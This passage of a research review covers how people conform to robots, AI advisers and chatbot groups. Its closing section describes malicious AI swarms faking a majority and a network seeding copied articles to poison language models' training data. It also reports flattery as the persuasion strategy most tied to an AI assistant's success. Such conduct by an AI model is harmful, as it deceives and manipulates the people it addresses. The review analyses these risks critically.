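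Experts with a reason to concentrate made better use of two advisers. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams, each with two AI teammates. On questions that used the judge-advisor procedure, the players agreed on a first guess, saw both AIs' answers and explanations, then gave a final answer. Their first guesses were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time. A randomly chosen AI teammate would have been right 59% of the time.

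Teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed. Agreement is better evidence in a quiz than in a yes-or-no prediction. Two advisers who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question must give the same answer. A quiz question has many possible wrong answers, so two AIs are unlikely to give the same one by chance, though they may if they share a misconception. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct guess more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

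An AI that agreed with the players could also help them hold on to a mistake, unlike the dissenter who supported Asch's students. When one AI repeated a team's wrong guess and the other gave the right answer, the team stuck with a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Overall, teams failed to adopt an available correct answer only 3.9% of the time.

### Did the panels exert social pressure?

Tsuchiya and Baba argue that their panels exerted both informational and normative influence. The evidence for informational influence is fairly good. People switched most on the income task, where they also tended to rate the AI as more intelligent than themselves, and some said the majority was more likely to be right. Song and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that agreement among agents adds pressure but no credibility. The findings may differ because income predictions, unlike opinions about video games,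 have a right answer.

There is much less evidence of normative influence. Average ratings of pressure from the AI ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 and did not rise reliably with panel size. A few people described pressure in their comments, including one who "felt I had to go along" with a majority.

In each of the nine groups, the researchers also tested whether switching was correlated with how much pressure people reported and, separately, with how intelligent they thought the AI was. Pressure was correlated with switching in one group, and perceived intelligence was in two. About one of the eighteen tests would be significant by chance, so these correlations add little evidence. The study had no human panel for comparison.

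### Faces, names and a conversational tone

In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether people would conform more to advisers that seemed human. They gave each of 88 new participants a panel of three advisers that had photographs of real faces and human names, and that explained their predictions conversationally. They compared these participants with the people who had seen plain three-adviser panels in the first study.

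Making the panels more human-like had no reliable effect on accuracy or on any measure of reliance. People switched to the majority's answer 63% of the time with human-like panels and 64% with plain ones on the income task, 41% and 40% on the reoffending task, and 52% and 45% on the dating task. Averaged over the three tasks, the human-like panels increased switching by about 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 10, so a large effect is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

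In a separate check with 61 people, the changes raised the rating for whether the assistant seemed to have a personality from 1.4 to 4.1 out of 6, but the rating for competence stayed at about 4.1 or 4.2. If people follow a panel mainly because they think it is likely to be right, the changes should not affect how much they rely on it.

People felt more in control of their income predictions with the human-like panels than with the plain ones, and found the human-like panels' advice on dating more useful. On the income task, people who felt more pressure from the human-like panel also switched more often (a correlation of 0.42), so faces and names may affect some people even if the average effect is small. However, the researchers tested several correlations, and this one did not appear on the other two tasks.

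## What happens when machines and humans share a group?

Adults barely yielded to all-robot groups in experiments, but Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, considered this an incomplete test because people still outnumber machines in most workplaces and classrooms. They ran Asch's line task with 190 students in China. The group had one robot and two human confederates, according to Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*. Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues (2023), in *Asch Meets HRI*, identify the robot as a Nao. Students conformed to the mixed group, but less than when a person took the robot's place.

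Two people who agree on a wrong answer already exert some pressure, so this result does not show how much the robot added. Asch's students yielded far more often to three opponents than to two, so conformity should come close to the level for three people if participants treated the robot as a full member, and stay at the level for two if they ignored it. Qin and colleagues' finding that a robot had less effect than a person is evidence against full membership, but only a comparison with the same two people and no robot could rule out that participants ignored it.

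The researchers also made the robot a dissenter. When the robot gave the right answer and contradicted the two people, students conformed less and answered more accurately. A human dissenter had a similar but stronger effect. When the robot gave a different wrong answer, students again conformed less, but their accuracy did not improve.

Having an ally may explain only part of the drop in conformity, because a dissenter in a group of three also reduces the majority from three to two. This doesn't affect the comparison between right and wrong dissenters, since both leave a majority of two. Students had only three lines to choose from, so those who abandoned the majority's answer without becoming more accurate must have chosen the other wrong line, which the robot had named. Some students therefore seem to have copied the robot's mistake, unless accuracy rose by too little to detect.

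### Changing the proportion of humans

*Mixing It Up* (Hertz, Shaw and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that assigned participants to one of five groups with different proportions of humans and computers. Each participant did a social task, where people might seem more expert, and an analytical task, where computers might. The researchers measured how often participants gave the group's answer on critical trials.

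Participants conformed more on the analytical task than on the social task, but this difference is hard to interpret because people may have found one task harder and made more mistakes of their own. Comparisons within a task are safer. On the social task, conformity rose with the number of humans in the group, while on the analytical task the mix of humans and machines had no detectable effect.

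People may weigh each group member's answer by how competent that member seems. A computer's opinion would then count for less than a person's on a social question, but for about as much on an analytical one. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that humans simply exert more social pressure than computers. If they did, adding humans should have increased conformity on both tasks.

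*Why do we follow robots?* (Masjutin, Laing and Maier, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 103 people each faced a human majority, a robot majority and a mixed majority. They conformed most to the mixed majority and least to the robots. Normative influence helped to explain conformity to humans, and informational influence conformity to robots. Both played a part with the mixed majority, which may be why that majority had the largest effect.

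Another possible reason is that people and robots are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason, so an answer that both give may seem more credible than one that only people or only robots give. However, everyone in this experiment met all three kinds of majority and could compare them, which may have made the differences larger than they would be among people who met only one kind.

Qin and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this, because replacing a person with a robot reduced conformity. The two findings are compatible if a robot contributes mainly information. When the lines are easy to judge, participants do not need that information, so the replacement only removes social pressure. When people are less sure of the answer, the robot's information could outweigh the lost pressure.

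People may also interpret a human's behaviour differently from a robot's. *Hard to Resist Quicker Decisions* (Lei, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of mixed groups in which participants conformed more when group members answered quickly. The effect was stronger when the fast answers came from humans, and differences in how confident the members seemed explained this. People probably expect a machine to answer quickly whether or not it is right.

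### Agreeing on a description

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of 24 members, some human and some AI. No one scripted the group's answers, and the AI members could change theirs too. Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, and described it in one English sentence. Members worked in random pairs and changed partners each round, for 40 rounds. After both partners had written a sentence, each saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were.

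A program calculated the score by turning each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Identical sentences scored 1. People earned more money the more closely they matched their partners, and the agents had instructions to maximise the same score. Participants knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were.

The experiment involved 127 people from Chinese universities in eight groups. Five of the groups had different proportions of agents, from none to three quarters. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an Alibaba model that can interpret images. The table gives the average similarity between members' final descriptions and two figures calculated from each group's make-up.

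| Agents | People | Rounds in which a person met an agent (average, out of 40) | Share of all pairs that were two agents | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 5 | 1% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 14 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 21 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 31 | 55% | 0.73 |

Compared with the all-human group, agreement was 8.0% higher with three agents, 23.1% lower with eight, 14.5% lower with twelve and slightly higher with eighteen.

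Chen and colleagues report p-values of 0.001 or less for the first three differences. But the numbers of participants imply that there was only one group at each proportion, so these p-values can reflect only variation within groups. Because the pairings are random and a phrase that happens to spread early can take over, two all-human groups might end with quite different scores. The rise, fall and recovery may be real, but showing this would take several groups at each proportion.

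The recovery with eighteen agents is also less impressive than it looks, because more than half of the pairs in the score are between two agents. If the agents' descriptions had an average similarity of 0.85 to one another, the pairs that included a person would need to average only 0.57 to produce the overall figure of 0.73. The group could therefore score higher than the all-human group even if its people agreed with other members much less than people in the all-human group did.

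### Did the people change their wording?

The descriptions provide better evidence that the six people in this group changed. In the group with three agents, the final vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit". In the group with eighteen, it was mostly geometric, with words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Another AI model rated the descriptions from the last five rounds from 0 to 1 on how far they compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with eighteen.

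The six people wrote a quarter of the descriptions in the second group. If they had made such comparisons as much as the first group did, their descriptions alone would have kept the average at 0.20 or above. The ratings for describing the figure as doing something fell from 0.39 to 0.00, so the people must have stopped doing that too. Chen and colleagues also call the agents' style less dense in information, but the difference was tiny (5.42 ideas per ten words against 5.32).

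The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the agents' initial wording and how far each agent moved towards the people's. If every person is paired with every agent in the group, their test statistics show how often the person had moved further. With three agents, the person had moved further in only 18 of 63 pairs. The count was 104 of 128 with eight agents, 129 of 144 with twelve and 103 of 108 with eighteen.

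People therefore did most of the adapting once agents made up a third of the group. The evidence that a small minority of agents adapts to people is much weaker, since it comes from three agents and the difference was not significant (p = 0.135). Chen and colleagues still recommend a low proportion of agents where people should continue to set the shared norms. They also suggest that an intermediate proportion could keep a brainstorming group from agreeing too early. Their experiment does not test this, because a low similarity score does not show that the differing descriptions were useful.

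### Why the agents had so much influence

The agents' descriptions started out much more alike than the people's, because the agents were all copies of one model. When choosing the figure, the researchers had the same model describe each candidate ten times and kept figures whose descriptions had an average similarity between 0.65 and 0.70. The agents were therefore probably about as alike before the game as the all-human group was after 40 rounds. Agents built on different models might start further apart and have less influence.

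The agents also changed less as they played. In the first 20 rounds, people took up more of their partners' wording than agents did. Both then became more consistent in their descriptions, but people had started out less consistent. From the first half to the second, the average similarity between a member's consecutive descriptions rose by 0.143 among people and by 0.059 among agents.

These two facts explain why the agents' wording can become dominant when there are many agents, even without any attempt to spread it. In the group with eighteen agents, a person met an agent in about 31 of 40 rounds and read much the same kind of description each time. Other people's descriptions were more varied and came up less often, so using the agents' wording was the surest way to earn money. With eight agents, a person met an agent in about a third of the rounds, and with twelve, in about half, so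 neither style was a safe choice.

One published figure makes the agents look more influential than they were. Chen and colleagues report that agents contributed 60.7% of the final words when they made up a third of the group. But the formula already adjusts for the number of agents and people, so equal influence per head would give 50% in any mix, not a third. The figure means that each agent used the eventual words about one and a half times as often as each person did when those words first appeared.

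The researchers applied the same formula to ideas by grouping descriptions with similar meanings. With eight agents, the reported ratio between the two measures implies a value of about 36% for ideas, below the 50% mark. The agents supplied more than their share of the words, but people still had more influence on what the group saw in the figure. With eighteen agents, the value for ideas reached 100%.

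### Resistance to wording that seems to come from AI

After the game, each person reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner was human or AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. In the groups with three, eight and twelve agents, people were less willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to an AI. In the group with eighteen agents, they were more willing to adopt them, by 0.88 points on a five-point scale.

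Chen and colleagues found that people resisted AI wording in groups with fewer agents and yielded to it in groups with more. They conclude that people resist at first and gradually yield to conformity pressure, but the comparison does not show the same people becoming less resistant over time. The reversal also comes from six people, who gave 54 ratings between them.

Across all four mixed groups, willingness was 0.46 points lower when people believed a partner was an AI, other things being equal. It was higher for descriptions close to the person's own or to the group's average. The analysis treated the 495 ratings as independent although they came from 55 people, so the estimates are less certain than they appear. The ratings may also have influenced the guesses about who was an AI, since someone who disliked a stiff, geometric sentence could have concluded that an AI wrote it.

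The researchers use "conformity pressure" to mean the pull of descriptions close to the group's average. Those descriptions also earned the highest rewards in this game, so people may have adopted them without feeling any pressure. Each round showed participants only one partner's sentence, so they never faced a united group. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how shared habits of speech form than about whether people abandon their own judgement. The participants were also writing in English at Chinese universities, so many may have been more willing than native speakers to borrow a fluent sentence.

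People in the group with eighteen agents agreed less with the group's final description than people in the group with three (p = 0.004). They had adopted wording they did not particularly like, which resembles compliance more than conversion. They also tended to see the AI as leading the group more, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.060).

### Stubborn, accommodating and weaker agents

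Chen and colleagues changed the agents' instructions in three further groups, each with eight agents and sixteen people. One set of agents was told to keep its wording stable and adopt a partner's expressions only if they fitted its own interpretation. Another was told to imitate its partners' phrasing. The researchers compared both sets with the original eight agents, which had only been told to maximise the score.

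Stubborn agents reduced agreement by another 9.6%, to about 0.48. The ratio of the agents' contribution to ideas to their contribution to words also rose from 0.60 to 1.30, which suggests that they had more influence on the content. The ratio alone does not show how much more, because it can rise when agents shape more of the ideas, supply fewer of the words, or both.

With accommodating agents, the ratio fell to 0.34, so people kept more control over what the group saw in the figure. Agreement did not change significantly (p = 0.27). By copying each new partner, these agents may carry one person's phrase to the next without helping the group settle on a shared one.

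The last group used a smaller model from the same series, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73. Chen and colleagues argue that the smaller model could not keep its wording consistent, so it had less influence and the people converged among themselves. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the group's score, because 156 of its 276 pairs included an agent. If inconsistent wording had kept the average similarity of those pairs down to 0.60, the people would have needed to average 0.89 among themselves, far above the 0.70 that the all-human group reached. More likely, the weaker agents came to describe the figure much as the people did.

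The result also shows that agents don't necessarily disrupt a group once they make up a third of it. Changing the model while keeping the numbers of agents and people the same affected agreement more than raising the proportion of agents from none to a third. Both models are well behind current ones. A more capable model might stick to its wording more consistently and have more influence, or it might adapt sooner to what its partners are saying.

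## What makes people yield more or less?

The experiments used such different tasks that it is hard to compare factors across them. Tsuchiya and Baba's income prediction task is an exception, because it shows the effects of three factors on the same measure. Going from one adviser to three raised the switch fraction by 10 percentage points, which could be chance. Giving the three advisers faces, names and a conversational tone changed it by 1 point. The gap between unanimous panels and panels with one dissenter was 40 points. Some of that gap probably reflects easier cases, but even half of it would exceed the other two effects.

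### Difficulty and type of question

People tend to follow machines more when they are unsure of the answer. The best evidence comes from experiments that vary difficulty within a single task. In one version of the line task, people judged clear or ambiguous lines alongside humans, robots or computers. They conformed a little with all three, however human the partners looked, and more when the lines were ambiguous. Some of that increase could be people misjudging the ambiguous lines on their own, though. Shiomi and Hagita describe an earlier experiment by Midden and colleagues in which on-screen agents influenced people only when the task was hard.

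*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) compared the influence of a machine with that of a human crowd. In three online experiments with 1,500 people in total, participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw a suggested number and guessed again. The suggestions differed only in their stated source, which was either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 other ...".

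The weight each person gave the advice was the distance they moved towards it divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, people gave the algorithm's number 0.108 more weight than the crowd's when the photograph was easy. When it was hard, they gave both numbers more weight, by 0.132 for the crowd's and 0.168 for the algorithm's, so most of the increase was not specific to the algorithm. The algorithm's extra increase of 0.036 is small, but it was almost the same in the other two experiments (0.038 and 0.037), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

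This result may not hold for other tasks. Bogert and colleagues note that in some earlier studies, difficulty did not affect people's preference for algorithms, or even reduced it. Their own participants also got advice from one algorithm, not a machine majority.

The type of question matters as well as its difficulty. In *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks*, Hedrih (2023) reports a study in which people conformed more to an AI when counting and more to a human when deciding what an image meant. Similarly, Hertz and colleagues found that adding humans to a group increased conformity on a social task but not on an analytical one. Both results suggest that people who are unsure turn to a machine mainly when they expect it to be good at the task.

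### Three machines or five?

Asch found that three human opponents were nearly as influential as fifteen. Experiments with machines have not found a similar levelling-off point:

| Experiment | Machines | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, agents disagree | 1, 3 or 5 chatbots | Shift towards the agents' opinion | Three beat one; five did not reliably differ from one |
| Song and colleagues, agents agree | 1, 3 or 5 chatbots | How much more extreme opinions became | Five beat three; one did not reliably differ from either |
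| Song and colleagues, paintings | 1 or 5 chatbots | Shift towards the agents' opinion | Five beat one |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, income | 1, 3 or 5 advisers | Switches to the panel's answer | 54%, 64% and 60%; no reliable difference |
| Shiomi and Hagita, lines | 2, 4 or 6 robots | Matches with the robots' wrong answer | Six beat two and four |

In the chatbot and panel experiments, five machines that disagreed with a person did not reliably sway them more than three did. Most groups had only about 30 people, so the estimates are too rough to show that three are enough. In the robot experiment, however, people yielded more when they heard five wrong answers before giving their own than when they heard three.

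Extra machines also contributed something different in each experiment, so there is little reason to expect the same threshold in all three. On the social issues, Song and colleagues divided a fixed set of arguments among their chatbots, so extra chatbots added no new arguments. Tsuchiya and Baba's extra advisers each added a vote and an explanation. Each extra robot only repeated the other robots' answer.

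Some evidence suggests that the number of machines has no effect. Xu and Lombard cite Lee and Nass (2002), in which four unanimous computer agents did not make people more compliant, although a unanimous human group did.

### Robots that speak in unison

Machines can coordinate far more precisely than people. In *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?* (2016), Shiomi and Hagita tested whether this precision makes a group more influential. Twenty adults compared ambiguous lines in three sessions with six 28 cm tabletop robots. In one session, five robots answered in turn, then the participant, then the sixth robot. In another, all six robots answered in unison and then looked at the participant. The robots were wrong on 12 of 18 trials in both of these sessions. In the remaining session, the robots did nothing while the participant answered.

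Participants felt more pressure when the robots spoke in unison, but their average rating was still below the midpoint of a seven-point scale. They made somewhat more mistakes than they did alone (p = 0.07). However, they did not choose the robots' wrong answer reliably more often than when the robots took turns (p = 0.24).

If people make more mistakes but don't move towards the group's answer, distraction is the more likely explanation. Participants enjoyed the session with synchronised robots more than the one in which the robots took turns, and several called the synchronised robots cute.

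The analysis could also have missed some conformity. The researchers excluded two people because they made no mistakes in at least one session. This rule would exclude someone who judged every line correctly when alone and then followed the robots, which is the behaviour the experiment was designed to detect. With only 18 people left, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

People who felt more pressure did not give reliably fewer correct answers, whereas in the card game, people who reported more pressure also switched more often. But the sample was small, and even the stronger of the two correlations (−0.29, when the robots took turns) is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.67 to 0.20.

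Answering in perfect unison might even make a group of robots less convincing. Six robots that say "B" at the same instant are obviously under common control, so people may treat their answers as one answer. Robots that took turns and sometimes hesitated could seem more independent, even if the same program controlled them.

### Why results on human-likeness conflict

Researchers use "human-likeness" to mean several things that can vary separately. A robot may have a human shape but a synthetic voice. A text program with no body or voice can still belong to the user's team or seem to be an expert.

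A humanlike appearance and voice have so far had little effect on how much people yield, both with Beckner and colleagues' robots and with Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of advisers.

Xu and Lombard (2017), in *Persuasive computing*, studied group membership. They had 72 American students discuss three dilemmas in a text-only program with three other "members", and told the students that these members were computer programs. Each student first picked a colour. The programs then picked the same colour for half the students and different colours for the other half. The researchers also told half the students that the whole group would receive one shared score.

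The programs then took the opposite side on every dilemma, each giving a short argument, and the student answered again. Students who shared a colour with the programs identified with them more than the others did (4.68 versus 3.98 on a seven-point scale). Sharing a score with them made no difference. Students who identified more with the programs changed their answers slightly more.

This experiment is good evidence that a trivial cue can make people feel some kinship with software, but weak evidence that it makes them conform. The researchers randomly assigned the colours but not the feeling of kinship, and people who readily identify with a program may also be easier to persuade. They did not report whether students in the same-colour groups changed their answers more than the others.

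The measure of conformity was also poor. It scored any shift away from the programs as zero, so students who changed their answers at random would still appear to conform. Students' scores were barely consistent across the three dilemmas, with a reliability of 0.22, whereas researchers usually want at least 0.7.

Xu and Lombard argue that identification worked partly by making the programs feel like real social partners. However, students rated this feeling after the discussion, so they could have felt it because they found the programs convincing. Every student also faced three programs, so the experiment can't show whether a group has more influence than one program.

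Shared identity may have more effect when it is based on more than a colour. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which several AI personas that shared participants' identities encouraged behaviour such as donating.

Apparent expertise is a separate factor, and it could explain why people in the study that Hedrih describes preferred an AI's count but a human's interpretation of an image. Someone can think a machine is good at counting without feeling kinship with it. If an experimenter makes a robot look more human and people also assume it is more competent, the result won't show which change mattered. A clearer experiment would vary appearance and reputation separately, for example by giving both a humanoid robot and a plain screen either a good or a poor record on the task.

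### Do people argue less with an AI?

People's beliefs about how a machine forms its opinions can change how they respond to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, which opposed the participant's initial view.

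People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that participants were more open to the AI's case because they saw little point in arguing with it.

The same system wrote the replies under both labels, so better arguments from the AI cannot easily explain the result. Arguing back less may have made people easier to persuade, but it could also be a sign that they were already being persuaded, since people who half agree with a partner argue less. Experimenters could test this by asking some participants to write objections and checking whether the difference between the labels disappears.

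Other research found no advantage for the AI label. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject. Whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human expert made no difference. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, a similar study of 554 people, concludes in its full title that chatbots work "despite being perceived as AI".

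The comparison partner may explain some of this disagreement. Tomaino's participants compared an AI with an ordinary person, whom they might have expected to persuade. Few people would expect to persuade an expert in the expert's own field, so arguing with an expert might have seemed as pointless as arguing with an AI. The topic may also matter, since facts can settle a question about a conspiracy theory but not one about the best time to exercise.

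All these experiments used a single AI, so it is unclear how people would respond to a group. People might argue even less with five chatbots if each one seems impossible to persuade. But people who believe the chatbots' opinions are fixed in advance might see their agreement as meaningless. Some of Lee and Lee's participants did suspect that the agents were scripted when all three opposed them.

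### Do people notice that an AI is always wrong?

People also respond to a machine's accuracy when they can learn how accurate it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, again mostly with a single AI assistant. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mainly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

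When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, with no reliable difference between them. People generally trusted the assistant at first and lost trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

The difficulty of the questions helps to explain why people needed feedback. In a pilot study, students got only 47% of them right, which is about what they would get by guessing. A person can try to judge an assistant by how often it agrees with her. If she is right with probability a and the assistant is right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

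a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

When a is 0.5, the assistant agrees with her half the time whatever p is, so one that is always wrong agrees as often as one that is always right. When a is 0.99, an assistant that is always right agrees with her 99% of the time, and one that is always wrong agrees 1% of the time.

The second case is close to what adults faced in Vollmer and colleagues' line task, where the lines were easy enough for people to see when the robots were wrong. On hard questions, people can't easily tell whether a machine is right, and they are also more inclined to take advice.

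Past accuracy may affect the influence of machines more than that of people. In the last of the four experiments, a history of good advice helped AI assistants more than human advisers. In Bogert and colleagues' third experiment, half the suggested numbers were twice the true figure. This reduced the weight people gave to the crowd's number by 0.11 and to the algorithm's by a little over 0.14. The difference between the two reductions was only just significant (p = 0.043).

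AI assistants also persuaded people more often than human advisers did, 83% of the time compared with 65%. Unlike in Tomaino's experiments, the human advisers were other participants making their own case, so the AI's advantage could come from better arguments as well as greater trust. Conversations with the AI were more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, and flattery was the strategy most closely linked to success. These results suggest that findings about robots that only call out a line number may not apply to chatbots.

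Jones and colleagues did not test groups of AI assistants. Several assistants that share a mistake could make the problem worse, because each would seem to confirm the others. If one assistant disagreed, the person would know that at least one was wrong, but without feedback they wouldn't know which.

### Age, sex, privacy and culture

Three robots caused more extra mistakes among children aged 7 to 9 than among adults, but the children were also less sure of the answers, so age may not be the reason. Bower reports in *Science News* that the psychologist Paul Harris also asked which of the robots' actions influenced the children. For example, the robots sometimes turned their heads towards the child. An experimenter could test whether this mattered by having the robots give the same answers while looking straight ahead.

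In Shiomi and Hagita's later experiment with two, four or six robots, women gave the robots' wrong answer more often than men (p = 0.008). Women also reported less confidence in their own answers and more influence from the robots. Bond and Smith found a similar difference in human groups. But ordinary mistakes could explain some of the gap in the robot experiment, which had only 27 women and 27 men.

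Whether people answer publicly or privately makes a large difference to conformity in human groups, but researchers have studied it much less with machines. The teams of Vollmer, Song, and Tsuchiya and Baba did not compare public and private answers.

An experiment on privacy would have to specify who can see the answers. A participant might not care what a robot thinks of her but still feel embarrassed in front of the researcher who programmed it. One group's answers could go only to the robots, and another's only to the researcher. With a chatbot, the researchers would also have to convince people that nobody would read the conversation later.

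Researchers also haven't isolated the effect of culture. Bond and Smith found more conformity in collectivist societies, and Bower notes that a culture's emphasis on individualism or on the group may affect how people respond to robots too. Machine groups have been tested in Japan, China, Germany, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, but the tasks and machines varied along with the country. For instance, the results from six robots in Kyoto can't be compared directly with those from three in Plymouth, because the Japanese participants judged much harder lines. Running the same task in several countries, with a human group and a solo group in each, could show whether culture changes how people respond to machines in particular or to majorities in general.

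## What happens when people do not know the majority is made of machines?

People who mistake a group of bots for a group of people have no reason to respond to it differently, so the findings on human majorities should largely apply.

A hidden machine majority also misleads people about how much evidence they have. Suppose five strangers on a forum all say that a rumour is true, and people like them are right about such rumours 60% of the time. If the rumour was as likely to be true as false beforehand and the five judged it independently, the odds that it is true become

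(0.6 / 0.4)⁵ = 7.6 to 1

or a probability of 88%. If one operator runs all five accounts and would have posted the same thing whatever the truth, the posts contain no information and the probability should stay at 50%. A reader who doesn't know about the operator cannot tell the two situations apart.

Experiments with human groups may overstate how much people conform online. Asch's students sat in a row and had to answer aloud, while someone reading a public feed can scroll past without responding. Small private chats are closer to Asch's experiment. Dolan (2026), in *People shift their political opinions to match the room*, points out that silence can attract unwanted attention when the other members know one another and expect to talk again.

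### A group chat with three AI coworkers

Dolan's article reports two experiments with 360 Americans by Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company and that three coworkers had invited them to an informal group chat. One coworker raised a topic, gave an opinion and asked what the participant thought. The topics were guns, immigration, abortion, compulsory childhood vaccination and teaching about gender in primary schools, with five rounds of messages on each.

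AI agents played the coworkers and consistently took either liberal or conservative positions. GPT-5.2, a language model, then rated the participant's stated position in each exchange from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The average was +0.21 in the conservative chats and −0.56 in the liberal ones, a gap of 0.77 points. In the second experiment, participants reported their ideology beforehand. Adjusted for this, the averages were +0.12 and −0.38, a gap of 0.50.

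However, participants knew from the start that their coworkers were AI, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026), a French news report on the study. The experiments are therefore further evidence that people adjust what they say to groups they know to be machines, as Song and colleagues found with disclosed chatbots.

The role-play makes the result harder to interpret. Participants who knew that no real colleague was present may have written what they thought a tactful new employee would write. If so, the chats show how people expect to behave among colleagues, which may be a fair guide to real workplaces but is weak evidence of pressure from the agents themselves.

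Dolan takes the findings to suggest that what people say in everyday political conversations doesn't always match their private beliefs. That is plausible, but without private answers from after the chat, we can't rule out that the coworkers changed some participants' minds.

The scoring could also have widened the gap. The model rated participants from whole exchanges, so the coworkers' messages may have affected how it scored ambiguous replies. For example, it might rate "I can see why people feel that way" as conservative in one chat and liberal in the other. Raters who saw only the participant's messages would avoid this problem.

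Actu Alt Plus reports that participants' own ideology explained 22% of the differences between them in the second experiment, while the type of chat explained 4%. These percentages are squared correlations, so they understate the chat's relative importance. The correlations are about 0.47 and 0.20, which means ideology mattered a little more than twice as much as the chat. If the two groups were equally large, the 0.50-point gap between them, which explains 4% of the variance, is about 0.4 standard deviations. But the groups were under opposite pressure, so each type of chat may have moved people only about half that far compared with a neutral chat.

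A proper test of hidden identity would use the same chat and messages for everyone, but tell some participants that their coworkers were people and others that their coworkers were AI. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, shows how to create a convincing human group online. One participant joined a video call with six confederates whose cameras and microphones were on. The confederates all gave the same scripted answers, and the participant always spoke after four of them. Participants also entered each answer on an individual form, so researchers could compare their spoken answers with less public ones.

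### How a swarm could fake a majority

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, gives the fullest account of the fear that AI could manufacture such groups on a large scale. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can operate across several platforms.

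Older botnets mostly repeated the same message from many accounts, which made them fairly easy to detect. A swarm could give each account its own history, slang and posting times. It could also test many versions of a message, keep the ones that worked and stay in a community for months before trying to influence it.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms could use these abilities to create synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement produced by machines under common control. The agents would introduce a claim in several unconnected communities and like one another's posts. A reader who saw both left-wing and right-wing accounts make the claim might conclude that people of all kinds believed it. Readers would then move towards the apparent majority view, and some would repeat the claim, adding real people to the false majority.

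The damage could extend beyond the people a swarm persuades. The average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than an expert's guess because their mistakes cancel out, but this works only if the guesses are fairly independent. If a swarm pushes many people toward the same mistake, averaging their guesses does not remove it.

This argument is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues call the routes to harm "conditional claims". For synthetic consensus to work, the accounts must pass as people, and enough readers must see several of them. Those readers must then treat the accounts as independent of one another and change their views. The strength of the evidence varies greatly between these steps.

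There is good evidence that AI can pass as human in short texts. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-generated falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by humans. It is less clear that enough people would see posts from AI accounts. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to its posts, so most users saw far too few to perceive a majority. Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

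Schroeder and colleagues attribute some of that campaign's limits to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI could reduce. They add that the campaign aimed to spread distrust as well as to persuade. But cheaper posts don't necessarily reach more people. A swarm would still have to get past the same recommendation systems and compete for the same attention, and nobody has yet measured how much better it would do.

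Schroeder and colleagues support the last step, changing people's views, by citing experiments in which a chatbot shifted deep-seated beliefs. Those experiments show that AI can argue well in a conversation, but they don't show that a crowd of accounts changes minds by appearing to agree. The best evidence for the effect of a crowd still comes from conformity experiments with human groups.

Schroeder and colleagues' strongest real example of coordination is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. They infer that the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects training data for language models. If the copied articles influence the models, a person could ask several chatbots about a claim and get the same false answer from each, without any bot posing as a person.

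### Proposed defences

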